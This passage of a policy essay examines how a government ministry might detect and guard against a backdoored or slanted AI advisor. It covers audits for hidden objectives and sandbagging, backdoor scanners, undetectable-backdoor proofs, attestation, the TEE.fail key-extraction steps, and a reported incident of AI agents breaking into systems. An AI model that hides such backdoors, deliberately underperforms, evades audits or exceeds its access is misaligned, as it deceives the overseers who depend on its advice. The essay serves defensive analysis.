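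Organisations often answer worries about AI advice by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, which is known as keeping a human in the loop. The ship is good evidence for this view, because people stopped the boarding. So are the cadets, who usually resisted wrong advice even with only seconds to look. In the larger aircraft study, people with perfect practice scores changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got every practice aircraft wrong. An official who has spent ten years on steel has knowledge of the subject that no software filter has, and can remember what the last quota did, ring the embassy and refuse to sign.

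But expertise helps most when the expert has evidence that didn't pass through the advisor, as the cadets did with the aircraft in front of them. If the advisor chose the figures, summarised the studies and sorted the cables, the ten-year veteran is applying good judgement to a slanted file. People who know a subject can also still be persuaded. In the study of debaters, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew the issue fairly well, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

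Time pressure makes this worse, and adopting AI tends to create it. Kahn and colleagues cite an American army unit that used the Maven targeting system to do with 20 people what had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which made each person responsible for about a hundred times as much output. The ministry makes 400 decisions a year, or about eight a week. If properly checking the sources behind one briefing takes six hours, checking eight takes 48, which is more than one analyst's working week. The ministry probably bought the advisor to save those hours.

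Under such pressure, people also skip formal checks. After an American missile killed more than 150 people at an Iranian elementary school, critics suspected AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former officials who instead blame the people who compiled target lists and missed changes in satellite photographs. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it remains unclear whether anyone had started an optional vetting process. Human review can therefore fail even without faulty advice, and an attacker gains whenever busy staff treat a review as optional.

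Training is the best reply to these objections, and the West Point result gives some reason for hope, but it matters what people learn. The curve that Horowitz and Kahn found suggests that a brief introduction might move staff from wary ignorance to overconfidence, although they compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the researchers described the source of advice as extensively tested. Trusting a tested source is usually sensible, but staff would also trust a compromised advisor that had passed its tests. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Staff would thus be more likely to accept slanted advice on steel from an advisor that had been excellent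 on fisheries and textiles.

Warnings seem to work less well than training. People who recognised that the chatbot was biased still shifted in the direction of its bias, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A specific warning, such as telling the steel desk to distrust this month's cost estimates, might work better, but someone must already know where the slant is to give it.

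General suspicion of the advisor can also lead to mistakes. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that output. They also report that both cadets and civilians failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of the rounds analysed. This figure seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who therefore didn't need to switch, so it probably overstates how much people distrust AI. If officials learned to reject whatever the advisor recommends, an attacker who knew this could have it recommend the opposite of what the attacker wants.

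A human decision-maker can catch false claims that are checkable if somebody has time to check them. Approval from a person who has read only the advisor's briefing adds very little protection against selection and omission. The ministry would do better to pick a few close, high-stakes decisions and have an analyst build each case from the original sources before seeing the advisor's version. A second opinion from another model may also help if it doesn't draw on the same slanted material.

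### Escalation, trust and attribution

When advice concerns a military rival, one changed decision can have consequences that later correction can't undo. In *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, RAND Europe warns that attacks which disrupt, deny or manipulate AI in military systems and critical infrastructure could undermine strategic stability, roughly a situation in which rival powers have little reason to strike first or escalate a crisis. It links the danger to credibility, escalation, trust and attribution. It adds that research on military AI has mostly concerned the benefits of systems that work, so governance proposals rarely address attacks on them.

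Suppose that, in the cargo ship example, a third country had planted the false finding about the nuclear components. Washington would have believed it was stopping a dangerous shipment, while Beijing would have seen an unprovoked armed boarding. Each government might then have responded to what it thought the other intended, while the country responsible remained undetected.

Attribution would be difficult because chatbots make such mistakes even when nobody has tampered with them. Investigators might well have blamed the report on an ordinary error and looked no further. Perhaps more dangerously, a government embarrassed by an accidental error could suspect sabotage, or claim it because that was convenient, and retaliate against an innocent country.

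Exposing the attack would not restore trust straight away either. Officers who had nearly boarded a ship over invented cargo might hesitate at the next warning, even if it were true, and that hesitation might be enough for an attacker. If Beijing believed that somebody had compromised the advice reaching American commanders, it would also have less reason to believe an assurance that the boarding teams were standing down.

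## What testing the model can and cannot reveal

The West Point cadets trusted advice more when they heard that its source had been tested extensively. The trade ministry should therefore know how much its tests can reveal before it tells its analysts that the advisor has passed them. Black-box testers only ask the model questions and judge its answers, while white-box testers also inspect its weights and the numbers it computes to produce each answer.

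### Asking questions

A black-box tester needs access to the advisor, a set of questions and a way to recognise a bad answer. Recognising one is hard at the ministry because steel policy has no answer key. Testers can partly get around this by asking questions in pairs. They copy an old steel file, change only the exporting country's name, and ask the advisor to rank the options in both versions. If the rankings differ, somebody should find out why. The reason may be innocent, such as a treaty that covers only one of the two countries.

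One pair proves little, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Suppose an honest advisor would prefer the exporter's option in 50% of comparisons and a slanted one in 60%. In 20 comparisons, testers would expect the slanted advisor to prefer that option 12 times instead of 10, but chance alone typically moves the count by about two. In 400 comparisons, they would expect 240 instead of 200, and chance typically moves the count by about ten. Testers therefore need hundreds of questions on the same subject to detect a mild slant.

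The ministry also has to run its own tests on the complete advisor, and repeat them when any part changes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that tests in a chat window can't certify how the same model will behave inside a larger system, because a trigger may sit in a retrieved document, a stored memory or a tool description. A vendor's test report on the bare model doesn't cover the ministry's prompt or archive.

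### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a trigger appears in a fraction *p* of test questions, and that the testers always recognise the bad behaviour when they see it. The chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If the trigger appears in one question in 10,000 and the ministry asks 10,000 questions, the chance of missing it is about 37%. The ministry would have to ask about 30,000 questions to reduce that chance to 5%.

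The same formula gives a useful rule for a clean record. If *n* tests turn up no failures, the testers can set the formula equal to 5% and solve for *p*, which comes out close to

3 / *n*

After 10,000 tests without a failure, operators can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, but only for questions like the ones they asked. If just 20 of those tests were about steel, they can say with the same confidence only that the failure rate on steel is below about 14%.

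Judges can also overlook a missing option or a slightly skewed probability. If they recognise only one slanted answer in ten, the 10,000 tests are only as effective as 1,000 tests with perfect judges, and the chance of missing the one-in-10,000 trigger rises from 37% to about 90%.

A secret trigger phrase can be practically impossible to find by guessing. Suppose the attacker picked five tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 100,000^5, or 10^25, such phrases, so a tester who tried a billion of them would have one chance in 10^16 of hitting the right one. The attacker knows the phrase and can put it in a document that the advisor will read on the day of the steel decision. *p* can therefore be 100% that day, even though it is practically zero in the ministry's tests.

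Real backdoors are often less exact than this. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft found that part of a trigger can be enough to set one off. In the smallest model they tested, with 270 million parameters, a single one of the trigger's five tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. A tester could find such a token by trying each token in the vocabulary. Fragments also often worked on a model with 8 billion parameters, especially fragments of three or more tokens. They worked less often on a third model, Phi-4-mini. The researchers expect that an attacker could train a backdoor to be more exact.

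A trigger can also be a situation described in ordinary words that the tester would recognise, but the tester still has to think of the right combination. Suppose one test question in 200 concerns steel, one in 200 mentions a quota that expires this year, and one in 50 comes from the minister's office. If these features are independent, all three occur together in one question in two million. The ministry would need about six million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing that combination at least once.

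Testers can improve these odds by first asking who would gain. The ministry could list ten governments and companies with a stake in its decisions, choose 20 subjects and run 400 paired comparisons for each combination, or 80,000 in all. A program can ask that many questions, but people can't judge that many answers, and a second model judging in their place may overlook the same things. A search for favouritism may also fail because, according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers have already trained open-weight models to have secret loyalties that escape black-box audits.

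### Looking inside

A white-box test requires the weights, computers that can run them and a specialist who can interpret the results. The ministry has the weights because it runs a licensed copy on rented machines. A customer who reaches the model only through the vendor's website has to rely on the vendor, or on an outside auditor who has the vendor's permission.

The tester first gives the model a set of prompts and records its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. People cannot read these lists directly, so the tester interprets them with tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to tell the activations of normal behaviour from those of bad behaviour. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into features, many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as regulation or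 the French language. After finding a suspicious feature, the tester questions the model again to check whether it shows the behaviour.

These tools work very well when the tester already knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French computer science institute Inria, studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. Features from sparse autoencoders separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly. But a feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily control the behaviour, so a tester who disables it may leave the backdoor working.

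Results are much weaker when testers don't know the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues knew what the backdoor did and only had to find out when it activated, an advantage few operators would have. They also tested only triggers with a meaning, such as a certain year. Their white-box methods recovered the trigger in toy backdoors but failed in more realistic ones.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried to detect hidden behaviour without knowing either the behaviour or its trigger. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The two models should then agree on ordinary prompts. Those prompts don't elicit the hidden behaviour, so the clean model never learns it, and the two still differ when a prompt comes near the trigger. The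 tester runs both models on a large new set of prompts and reads the ones where they differ most.

One of the test backdoors built by Haselhorst and colleagues resembles the ministry's problem. The model favoured redistribution only when a prompt both claimed a connection to the federal government and asked for a policy position. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models differed and scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the groups most relevant to the backdoor all come first. The ranking for the policy backdoor scored about 0.62, compared with 0.31 for a random order. On the top ten groups alone, which a busy tester would read first, it scored 0.32, compared with 0.02 for a random order. This was the lowest top-ten score among their four backdoors. The highest, about 0.74, was for a model that quoted Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans.

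The method can point a tester towards the right subject, even for a political slant that appears only when two conditions are met. It depends on having test prompts that touch on that subject. Haselhorst and colleagues added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers by hand, on the grounds that any large collection would contain such prompts. The method also needs a clean model for comparison. A vendor's legitimate extra training in trade law might stand out in the same way as a backdoor, and only more questioning could then tell the two apart. The researchers also tried training a backdoored model to evade the method, but could not do so without weakening the backdoor, though a determined attacker might think of something they did not try.

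### Blind audits

In a blind audit, researchers plant a behaviour in a model, and other people try to find it without being told what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known one. The audited model had learned to seek high scores from the system that graded it in training, and further training had taught it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the hidden objective. It also cites a later exercise by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests.

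Three teams' success is encouraging, but the exercise involved only four teams and one model, and the same people cannot repeat it once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and the single model with 56. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. They built four versions of each, combining two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to reveal it when asked. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions.

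The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target and, in most runs, use one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. Each combination of target and tool got 16 runs.

| What the investigator could use | Kind of test | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Black-box | 35.5% |
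| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic tester with its standard scenarios | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Activations altered to make answers more honest | White-box | 22.3% |
| A helper model that starts the target's answers in many ways and lets it finish them | Black-box | 51.6% |
| A helper model that has the target write the user's side of conversations | Black-box | 53.2% |
| A helper model that gives the target many raw texts to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |

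The three best tools all used a second model to produce a wide variety of inputs. When the investigator had to think up the inputs for the same techniques itself, it did no better than with chat alone. For example, it never used the raw-text tool in two thirds of the runs where it had that tool. Operators who copy this approach should therefore focus on generating varied tests, although some hosted services don't let customers control the input closely enough.

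White-box tools were less effective than these, but they could still help. Some of the models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On one version, the investigator identified this in one run out of 16 when it could only chat with the model. Sparse autoencoders raised that to eight by pointing it to features about regulation, and a black-box tool with a helper model raised it to 15. In another case, models gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped there, but a black-box tool with a helper model found the favouritism in 14 or 15 runs out of 16. That is good news for the ministry, because the behaviour depended on who was asking.

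How the target was trained affected the results more than which tool the investigator used. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Models were easier to audit if they had learned a behaviour from documents describing it than from example conversations. They were harder to audit if they had been trained against disclosure with the stronger of the two methods. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An attacker would presumably try to build a model like those in the hardest group, so 22% is a better guide for the ministry than 58%.

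These figures may overstate what an operator could achieve. Every model had a fault to find, and the investigator knew that, so the study doesn't measure how often an auditor would accuse a clean model. The investigator could also make nine wrong guesses without penalty, whereas at the ministry each one would start an inquiry into an honest advisor. False admissions could then mislead that inquiry. In the study, the tool meant to make answers more honest often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time pursuing them.

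A stronger investigator than Haiku might use the tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap between what a tool reveals and what the investigator concludes from it may narrow as such agents improve. But the planted behaviours came from short, narrow training, which the researchers note can leave traces that make a model easier to audit than one whose bad behaviour is more diffuse.

### Scanning for backdoors

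An audit takes judgement and time, so governments and companies would like a scanner that checks a model's files and reports whether the model has been compromised. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to build one. The programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations, like the ministry, get theirs from somebody else and never see the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches.

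Weight analysis is a fast method that looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It worked best on small models when the testers had a set of reference models to compare with. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would produce suspicious behaviour. It takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, particularly as the models grew. Neither method carried over easily from one field to another, so a team with a good detector for image recognition needed a lot of new work to handle text.

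The programme also found triggers that nobody had planted. A model trained on photographs in which cows always stand on grass may learn to rely on the grass, and an attacker who discovers this can exploit it much like a planted backdoor. A trigger is therefore not proof of tampering. An untouched model might rank quotas lower whenever a file mentions the car quotas of the 1980s, because much of its training text criticised them. The ministry would still want to correct this, but it shouldn't accuse anyone of tampering because of the trigger alone.

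The report calls large language models an unsolved security problem. It describes traditional detection methods as obsolete and too computationally demanding, because the number of possible inputs is so large and triggers can be so subtle.

Less than two weeks after the date on that report, a team at Microsoft published a scanner for language models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid the search through all possible inputs by getting the model to reveal candidates. Models memorise parts of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

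1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue, 510 times with different settings. Some of the resulting text repeats training examples.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in this text.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and measures three signs of a trigger. The model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer departs from the usual one.
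4. It takes the ten most suspicious candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour by more than a set amount.

The team tried this on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The team had made 45 of the 47 backdoored models itself.

| Kind of model | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that produces one fixed sentence | 41 | Found 36 (88%) |
| Backdoor that makes the model write insecure code | 6 | Found 5 (83%) |
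| No backdoor | 13 | No false alarms |

This is a real advance because the scanner needs no examples of the backdoor in action and no further training of the model. In the five missed models of the first kind, it either failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or didn't rank it among the ten best candidates. It raised no false alarms on thirteen clean models, but that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. Even at a rate of 2%, if one public model in 1,000 had a backdoor, scanning 1,000 models would produce about 20 false alarms for a single real backdoor.

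The scanner also covers only some kinds of backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that it needs the model's files and works best when a trigger leads to one fixed response. The company advises using it as one part of a broader defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they studied mainly fixed trigger phrases, and that attackers can also use triggers that vary with the context. The scanner's last step is also a problem for the ministry, because it measures either how alike the model's answers to different questions become or how much insecure code the model writes. A trigger that moved the quota from first place to third would probably affect neither, so somebody would have to design a new measure for slanted rankings.

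Relying on memorised examples may not always work either. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for memorisation of a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak evidence of it, although their own method could strengthen the signal. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly found that two earlier scanners detected fewer of their backdoored models than expected from the scanners' original papers, so detectors seem to work best on the kinds of backdoor they were designed to find.

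Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 1% chance that its model contains a backdoor, and the scanner finds nothing. If every possible backdoor were of the fixed-sentence kind, the chance would fall to about 0.12%. If only a third of the likely backdoors were of that kind and the scanner always missed the rest, it would fall only to 0.7%. The 1% and the third are invented figures, but a backdoor that secretly slants advice on steel is clearly not of the fixed-sentence kind.

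### The undetectability theorem

Some backdoors provably cannot be found by any practical test. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier, a program that only sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals. The bank checks it on a sample of past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a way to turn any refusal into an approval by altering an insignificant detail, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and it secretly sells applicants instructions for doing this.

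The first construction uses a digital signature, like the one that the approvers put on the ministry's system prompt. Roughly, the backdoored classifier checks whether the insignificant details of an application form a valid signature, and if they do, it gives the answer that the attacker wants. A tester could find such an application only by forging a signature, which the proof assumes is infeasible. Most internet security relies on the same assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a tester who can query both the original classifier and the backdoored one, using any method that runs in a reasonable time, cannot find even one input on which the two differ. The construction works on any classifier, but the guarantee covers only testers who query it, not someone who looks inside and sees the machinery for checking signatures.

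The second construction also withstands inspection, even when the tester has the complete classifier, its training data and the random numbers used in training. The attacker follows the agreed training method exactly and cheats only in choosing the random numbers, which look like honestly chosen ones. Distinguishing the backdoored classifier from a clean one would require solving certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for one training method, random Fourier features, and have a similar result, under a different assumption, for a simple kind of network with a single hidden layer.

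Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party must accept the risk of a backdoor. This follows if the attacker controls the training and uses their construction. They prove that undetectable backdoors exist, not that every real backdoor is undetectable. A careless attacker can still build one that a scanner finds, as happened with 36 of Microsoft's 41. Someone who plants documents on the web doesn't choose the random numbers in a vendor's training run, and Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors made by poisoning data are probably detectable. Large language models also learn by a different method from the models in the second proof, and they leave open whether the result extends to other popular methods.

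The ministry could still face the bank's problem if it used a simple classifier to decide which import applications need a closer look. The exporter would only have to choose the last digits of a tonnage figure, and no sample of past applications would reveal the problem.

An operator may be able to disable a backdoor that testers can't find. Training the model a little further might disrupt the hidden mechanism, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors can survive this. The operator could also add random noise to each input before it reaches the classifier, so that the attacker's carefully chosen digits no longer form a signature. This works if the operator knows roughly how large a change the attacker makes to the input, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare for it. Noise would also be awkward for the advisor, since an analyst can't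 randomly alter the figures in a steel file and still expect a sensible briefing.

The operator could also ask the vendor to prove mathematically that it carried out the agreed training correctly, using random numbers that it did not choose alone. Such proofs take considerably more computing than the training. They suit a customer who knows exactly which training to order and only rents the computing power. The ministry bought its model because it doesn't know how to train one, and a proof that the vendor followed its own training procedure would not tell the ministry whether that procedure was designed to compromise the model.

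## Proving that the approved system is the one running

Suppose the ministry tests its advisor for three months, finds nothing wrong and approves it. If an intruder swaps the weights a week later, the test results describe a model that is no longer in use. So the ministry needs to know both whether the approved system was sound, which is a matter for testing and audits, and whether the system that drafted this morning's briefing is the approved one. The second question is easier in principle, because answering it only requires checking whether two things are identical.

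### Fingerprinting the weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number called a digest. SHA-256, a common standard, produces digests of 256 bits, which allows 2^256, or about 10^77, possible digests. Changing a single weight in a model's file from 0.0132 to 0.0147 flips about half of the digest's bits, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. If the ministry's model has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, the file takes up 140 gigabytes, and a program that processes a gigabyte per second can compute its digest in 140 seconds.

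The ministry should also hash the small files that come with the weights. One of them sets the formatting around each message, and anyone who edited it could add an instruction about quotas to every conversation without changing the weights.

A digest helps only if the ministry has a trustworthy one to compare it with. An intruder who controls the model's download site could replace both the file and the published digest. Vendors can prevent this by signing the list of digests, just as the ministry's approvers sign the system prompt. But the vendor has probably signed every version it has released, so an intruder could install an old version with known flaws and it would still pass the check. The ministry should therefore sign its own list, naming the one version it has approved.

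Checking a program's digest is safer than trusting its name. During the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, some agents also attacked a store of software packages on OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's technical report (2026), they got the store to fetch a program they controlled and save it under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. A machine that asked for the trusted program by name could have received the agents' version, but would have rejected it if it had checked the digest.

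### The prompt and the archive

Organisations that check an advisor's weights often don't check the rest of the system. The system prompt is easy to hash because it is only a few pages long, but the model may also receive text added by the vendor and notes from the advisor's memory. The ministry should therefore hash the complete text just before the model processes it, and keep a copy.

The archive is harder because it changes every day, and each new document would change a single digest of the whole collection. A hash tree gets around this. The software hashes each document, then hashes those digests in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on until one digest remains. An archivist signs this last digest every evening. To check that a particular document belongs to a signed collection of a million, the software needs only about

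log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20

other digests. If every briefing lists the digests of the passages behind it, an analyst can later establish whether the steel study put the cost of the quota at 300 million or 500 million when the advisor read it.

The signed record also has to cover the search index and its ranking settings, because an attacker can push a study down to eleventh place without altering it. A false study that a librarian accepted in good faith will still have a valid digest.

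### Start-up and attestation

An approved file on disk doesn't prove that the server loaded that file. In a verified start-up, a small program built into the chip checks the next program before starting it. That program checks the one after it, and so on through the operating system to the serving software, which checks the weights. Many machines also record each step in a protected register. Software can't write a value of its choice there. It can only combine the digest *m* of the next component with the register's current value *r*:

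new *r* = hash(*r*, *m*)

The final value depends on every component and on their order. The machine measures a tampered program before running it, so the program can't later restore the value a clean start-up would have produced.

Attestation lets the ministry check this remotely. The manufacturer embeds a signing key in the device, as *πCreds* (2026) explains, and the device uses it to sign a measurement of the code it has loaded. The ministry first sends a new random number, which the device includes in the signed report so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The ministry verifies the signature and compares the measurement with its own approved list. It should make the comparison on its own machine, because if the cloud company does it and reports a match, the ministry is trusting the cloud company.

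Confidential computing combines attestation with protected memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works with Intel's TDX and Nvidia's GPUs. The processor encrypts the customer's memory with keys the host's software never has. The connection to the GPU is also encrypted, and the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. A cloud administrator with full control of the ordinary software should then be unable to read or alter the ministry's weights.

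However, the signed measurement covers only the software loaded at launch, and the weights, prompt and documents are usually loaded later. The ministry can solve this by putting the approved digests inside the launched program and having it refuse to load anything that doesn't match them. An attestation of the program then indirectly covers the weights too.

The measurement also describes only the launch. If someone changes the weights in memory afterwards, as Eclypsium did, a second report may still contain the original measurement. Memory encryption should block most ways of doing this from the host's software. Without it, the ministry depends on settings such as the IOMMU, which protects less than the first Rowhammer attacks on Nvidia cards suggested. Schneier on Security reports that a third attack, announced in April 2026, gained full administrative control even with the IOMMU on.

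### TEE.fail

Engineers call a protected area of this kind a trusted execution environment, or TEE. In October 2025, researchers showed that they could forge attestations from TEEs on fully updated server processors. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe how they did it:

1. They placed an interposer, a device that lets them watch the traffic, between a memory module and its slot. They built it from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.
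2. They modified the operating system so that the data they wanted passed through the one memory channel they could watch.
3. They exploited a weakness in the encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. By recording the ciphertexts of a table of values that the processor uses when it signs, they built a dictionary.
4. They watched the processor sign one attestation report, looked up each ciphertext in the dictionary and worked out the secret key.

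With the key, the researchers could sign a report for any software on any machine, including one with no protection. They ran a language-model application outside the protected memory, and it still passed Nvidia's attestation. They also presented an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own, and extracted signing keys from software in protected memory on AMD's newest server processors.

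The attack requires physical access to a server and control of its operating system, but the server needn't be the ministry's. A foreign intelligence service could buy one, take its time extracting the key, and use it to sign reports for an unprotected machine. It would then have to divert the ministry's questions to that machine. The cloud company could do this easily, but an outsider would have to break in first. Time isn't much of an obstacle, since WireTap, a related attack on older memory, took less than 45 minutes, according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

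The encryption still has no fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to repair current processors by updating their microcode, the processor's internal instructions. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the company's protection isn't meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigations. Intel's earlier protection for personal computers resisted such attacks because its encryption varied with every write, but Intel has discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic.

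Operators can check where the hardware is. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from particular processors known to be in secure buildings, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse their own machines. Either would stop the intelligence service that bought a server. But the ministry would have to get the list of processors from the cloud company, and so rely on the company for assurance that attestation was supposed to provide independently. A technician inside the company's data centre could still attack a listed machine.

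Other attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret from which each chip derives its attestation keys. Milan is an older generation, so the ministry can ask for newer processors instead. It is harder to find out what other flaws exist. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) note in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that proprietary components and undocumented functions make it harder for outsiders to examine the security of Nvidia's system.

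Confidential computing is still worth using because it greatly reduces the number of people who could alter the advisor, from anyone with an administrator's login at the host to those who can open a server or exploit a rare flaw. But a valid report doesn't rule out tampering by a hostile host.

### When the checking tool is corrupt

The ministry also has to trust the program that computes its digests. A corrupt one could print the approved digest whatever file it received. Reading the program's source code might not reveal the problem, as Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

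Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into the machine code that the computer runs. Thompson imagined a compiler that recognises the source of the login program and adds a secret password to the machine code. Anyone who read the compiler's source would see this trick, so he added a second one. The compiler also recognises its own source, and when it compiles a new version of itself, it adds both tricks to the machine code. The attacker can then delete both tricks from the source. Anyone who reads the source after that finds nothing wrong, but compiling it with the corrupt compiler produces another corrupt compiler. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself".

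David Wheeler developed a reply in the 2000s called diverse double-compiling. An inspector takes the suspect compiler's source and compiles it with a second, unrelated compiler. The result should behave like the suspect compiler, although its machine code will differ because different compilers translate the same source differently. The inspector then uses this result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is uncorrupted and compilation is repeatable, the second result must match the suspect's machine code bit for bit. To escape detection, an attacker would have to plant a matching corruption in both compilers. The second compiler can have other faults as long as it doesn't share that one.

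Hashing is much simpler to check. SHA-256 is a public standard, so the ministry can run two programs by different authors on two machines and compare the digests. The programs, like the two people who approve a prompt, need to be independent, so this check adds little if one administrator installed both.

Published builds extend the same idea to the serving software. If a supplier publishes its source code and the exact build process, outsiders can compile the program themselves and check that they get the same result. They cannot check the weights this way, because nobody outside the vendor has the training data, and repeating the training would cost about as much as the original training. The ministry can therefore confirm that it has the file the vendor signed, but not that the vendor made the file in the way it claims. So a model that an attacker poisoned during training can pass every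 check described so far with valid signatures.

### Running the answers again

The ministry can also run the same input through the approved weights on a second machine and compare the answers with the advisor's. This check doesn't depend on what the first machine reports about itself. It would also catch a change made in memory after start-up, if the change affected an answer the ministry reran.

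Two machines running the approved system can give different answers to the same question, however, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU may change the order depending on its type, its software and how many other questions it is processing at the same time. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model writes, and that changes the rest of the answer. In one experiment, the same question put to the same model 1,000 times produced 80 different answers, even though the model always chose the token with the highest score.

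Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, who cite that experiment, found a way to compare answers despite this noise. The checking machine doesn't write an answer of its own. It reads the original answer and computes, at each position, which token the approved model would have written next. An early disagreement therefore can't throw off everything after it. Models normally choose among likely tokens partly at random, so both machines use the same seed, a number that fixes the random choices. More than 98% of tokens then match exactly. Where they don't, the checker measures by how much it preferred its own token:

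margin = (score + random part of the checker's token) − (score + random part of the original token)

Rounding alone usually produces small margins, and a different model produces larger ones. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters, at false-alarm rates of no more than 1%.

| Change to the service | How much text the checker needed |
|---|---|
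| Weights compressed to 4-bit numbers | About 300 tokens |
| Wrong random seed | About 100 to 500 tokens |
| Stored intermediate results compressed to 8 bits | Typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens |
| Slightly more randomness in the choice of tokens | A few thousand tokens on matching hardware; not reliably detected for the largest model on mixed hardware |

These are faults and shortcuts, not deliberate edits to the weights, so the ministry should be careful about applying the results to an attacker who lowers the score of "quota" by three points. Suppose the approved model is evenly split between "tariff" and "quota". The altered model will nearly always write "tariff". In about half of those cases the approved model would have written it too, so the edit made no difference. In most of the others, the checker measures a margin of between zero and three at that word and little afterwards, because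 both models will justify a tariff once the word is there. Averaged over a briefing of 1,000 tokens, a margin of three is only 0.003. The ministry should therefore look for the largest single margin as well as the average. Karvonen and colleagues similarly found that measures emphasising rare, large deviations worked better for bugs that affect few tokens.

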